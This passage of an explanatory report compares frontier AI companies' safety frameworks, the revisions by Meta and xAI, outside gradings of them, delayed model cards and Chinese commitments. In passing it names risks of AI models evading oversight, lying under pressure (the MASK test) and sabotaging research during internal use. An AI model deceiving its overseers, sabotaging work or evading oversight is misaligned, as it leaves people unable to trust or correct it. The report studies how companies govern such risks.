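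| Google | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, evading oversight | Descriptions of ability, with earlier alerts | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable | Release, and some internal use |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | How much a model contributes to a listed route to catastrophe | Enough to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Release at High, development at Critical |
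| xAI | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Risk tiers that the text does not list | "Appropriate" measures | Development, release or use |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Four levels of ability | Measures suited to the level | Release and development |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated research | Descriptions of ability | "Appropriate safeguards" | Release |
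| NVIDIA | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, large-scale discrimination | Risk categories based on ability, use and autonomy | Security for the weights and limits on deployment | Development |

The frameworks are less alike than they look in a table. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, both use the labels "High" and "Critical" but define them differently. A model that greatly helped someone with little skill to make a known biological weapon would be Critical at Microsoft but probably only High at OpenAI, which reserves Critical for new kinds of weapon or for models that can do the work without people.

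METR's survey shows which elements a framework contains, but not how demanding they are. It found limits on deployment in all twelve frameworks, security for model weights in eleven, capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Some entries are already out of date. METR counted Anthropic among the eight before the company withdrew its general promise to pause, and Meta and xAI have rewritten their frameworks since the versions METR used.

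The frameworks also differ in how clearly they specify who decides on releases. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release. The board oversees compliance but has no stated power over releases. Google's framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and xAI's current text names nobody.

### Meta rewrites its promise to stop

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in April 2026, drops these words. It says Meta will carry out the measures in a table, which allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

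The Future of Life Institute's reviewers count this as a retreat from Meta's promise to pause. The wording is softer, but a later passage in the new framework still requires Meta to stop developing a critical model until tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Because the two passages set different standards, Meta could choose to follow the easier one.

The new version is stricter in other respects. The old thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe, so Meta could have argued that a rival's model would serve an attacker just as well. Now a model reaches the High threshold if its release could "substantially contribute" to such a route. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and introduced safety reports for its main releases.

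Some descriptions in Meta's framework are unusually concrete. One describes a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular software at much lower cost than expert teams, who would need a month or more to find them. However, Meta has not published the test scores that would put a model at High for chemical and biological weapons.

### xAI's numbers disappear

xAI's framework has changed more than any other in the table. In its February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) covered only future models that were not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, more than three months after that deadline.

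xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, contained two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Most other frameworks set thresholds for what a model is able to do, but these numbers measured how it behaved with its safeguards on. The second was also very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed. Still, an outsider with access to the tests could have checked both.

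xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, has neither number. It covers more dangers, and promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The new text borrows much of its language from the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, so it is odd that the numbers disappeared from this version. xAI may give regulators figures that it does not publish.

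The change resembles the earlier example in which a legal penalty makes a company prefer vague promises. But xAI wrote the December version to comply with California's law and kept the numbers in it, so the threat of a fine does not by itself explain why xAI removed them.

### Grading the texts

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

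These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. Comparing them with what AI companies already do is more useful. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where this framework would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Companies can appoint a senior risk officer or an internal auditor without any advance in the science of testing, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

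Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

The study grades documents, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is or whether it follows its framework. It checks whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and many scores depend on judgement. Its authors worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such frameworks, and the criteria come from a framework whose lead author was also one of the graders. The reasoning behind all 780 scores is published, so readers can challenge each one. The study predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks from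 Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table gives the grade for each company's framework and its overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Own public framework | Framework grade | Overall score |
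|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not, but Z.ai scored higher overall. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nothing tied them to release decisions. However, they were judging the August 2025 version of the framework, which xAI had already replaced.

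The overall score is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its framework, because it also covers privacy, watermarks, military contracts and other matters. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It campaigns for a pause in AI development, and some of the reviewers are advocates too, so companies may dispute their standard for an adequate grade. Anthropic came first in both studies, but the two results are not fully independent, because the index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

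In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight earlier commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Those eleven may have protected their weights and had good reasons to keep their security secret, but their rivals had no public evidence of a safeguard that every serious framework depends on.

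### Late reports and unfinished work

The clearest lapses involve documents that did not appear when outsiders expected them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. The company told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the launch. By then many people were already using the model, so the "experimental" label did little to reduce the risk.

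xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report at all. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but it had not published the results. A model card followed in August, about six weeks after the launch. In both cases the company may have done the tests on time. But a report that arrives after the release cannot help anyone outside the company object to it.

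In 2026 the disputes were more about when companies tested their models and put safeguards in place. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use". A model that can attack computer systems or sabotage research could do so during that period, before its public release. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about internal use.

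The institute also recorded how far each company had implemented its framework. It listed those of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI and Google as still in progress. Nobody outside the companies appears to have checked these descriptions. A company with an ambitious framework could also truthfully report less progress than one that had promised very little.

### China and open-weight developers

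DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but they and Z.ai signed a Chinese set of AI safety commitments under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute of the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, these include defining "realistic safety risk baselines", appointing someone responsible for safety, testing for security flaws and managing the risks of open-source releases. None of these measures ties a safeguard to a particular dangerous ability, as an if-then commitment does.

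China also has voluntary standards and official guidance on managing AI risk, including the risk of losing control. Shanghai and Shenzhen have binding rules for high-risk AI, but these do not apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are based elsewhere. The nearest Chinese equivalent to the Western frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings, but it does not bind the companies with the strongest Chinese models.

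The institute's reviewers described relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". A Chinese company could reply that it has less need to write its own rules because its government already supervises it closely. That reply would be stronger if the government's rules set thresholds for catastrophic risks. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. No leader of the other eight companies had done so. Signing did not commit Z.ai to anything about its own models, but it suggests that the company's lack of a framework is not simply due to a lack of concern.

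Frameworks are harder to write for companies that publish their models' weights, because filters and monitoring do not protect a model that others have downloaded. Meta's framework requires that safeguards for open releases withstand realistic attackers who train the model further, which few current safeguards could do.

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that still partly works after a model's weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, and published the weights in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing material about cyberattacks reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cut the improvement by about a sixth.

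This was real restraint, because Moonshot accepted a weaker model without a published threshold that required it to. But the sacrifice was limited, and someone with the right data could train some of the missing skill back in. Since Moonshot had not said what score would make a model too dangerous to publish, nobody could tell whether 81 percent was low enough or whether the company would do the same with its next model. A rival willing to show restraint only if Moonshot did would have no published threshold to rely on.

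### Anthropic's example or pressure from governments

The timing suggests that governments did more than Anthropic to spread the practice beyond the first three companies. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI could have copied Anthropic's policy at any time after September 2023, but had not done so when they signed at Seoul. They published their frameworks around the deadline set there.

xAI's history fits this explanation especially well. It dated its first draft February 10, 2025, the day the French summit opened. The December version came two days before California's law took effect, and the June 2026 version about a month before the EU began enforcing its rules. The August 2025 version is harder to place, because it followed both the start of the EU's obligations and the criticism of Grok 4.

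But governments were asking for something that some companies had already developed. METR found that many of the nine later frameworks contained the same elements it had identified in the first three. Companies' practices have also influenced lawmakers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American research institute CSIS, compared state bills and found that the strictest had failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. Anthropic may therefore have had its largest effect indirectly, by giving governments an example they could ask other companies to copy.

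Industry groups could also explain why the frameworks are similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, described in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) an emerging consensus that frameworks should cover CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Companies that discuss these matters together could write similar documents without copying a rival or obeying a government.

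Companies that faced only one kind of pressure would provide better evidence. If a close competitor of Anthropic adopted a demanding framework without having signed a commitment or faced a legal duty, that would suggest Anthropic's example had influenced it. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the nearest cases, and neither has a framework, but they may also care less about the opinions of Western staff and customers. Internal records would also help, especially if they showed whether managers first discussed a framework after losing recruits to Anthropic or after a call from a ministry.

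The same question arises when frameworks become weaker. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Meta's softer wording appeared about six weeks after Anthropic's change, which is consistent with Meta imitating Anthropic. But OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, so Anthropic's retreat cannot explain that clause.
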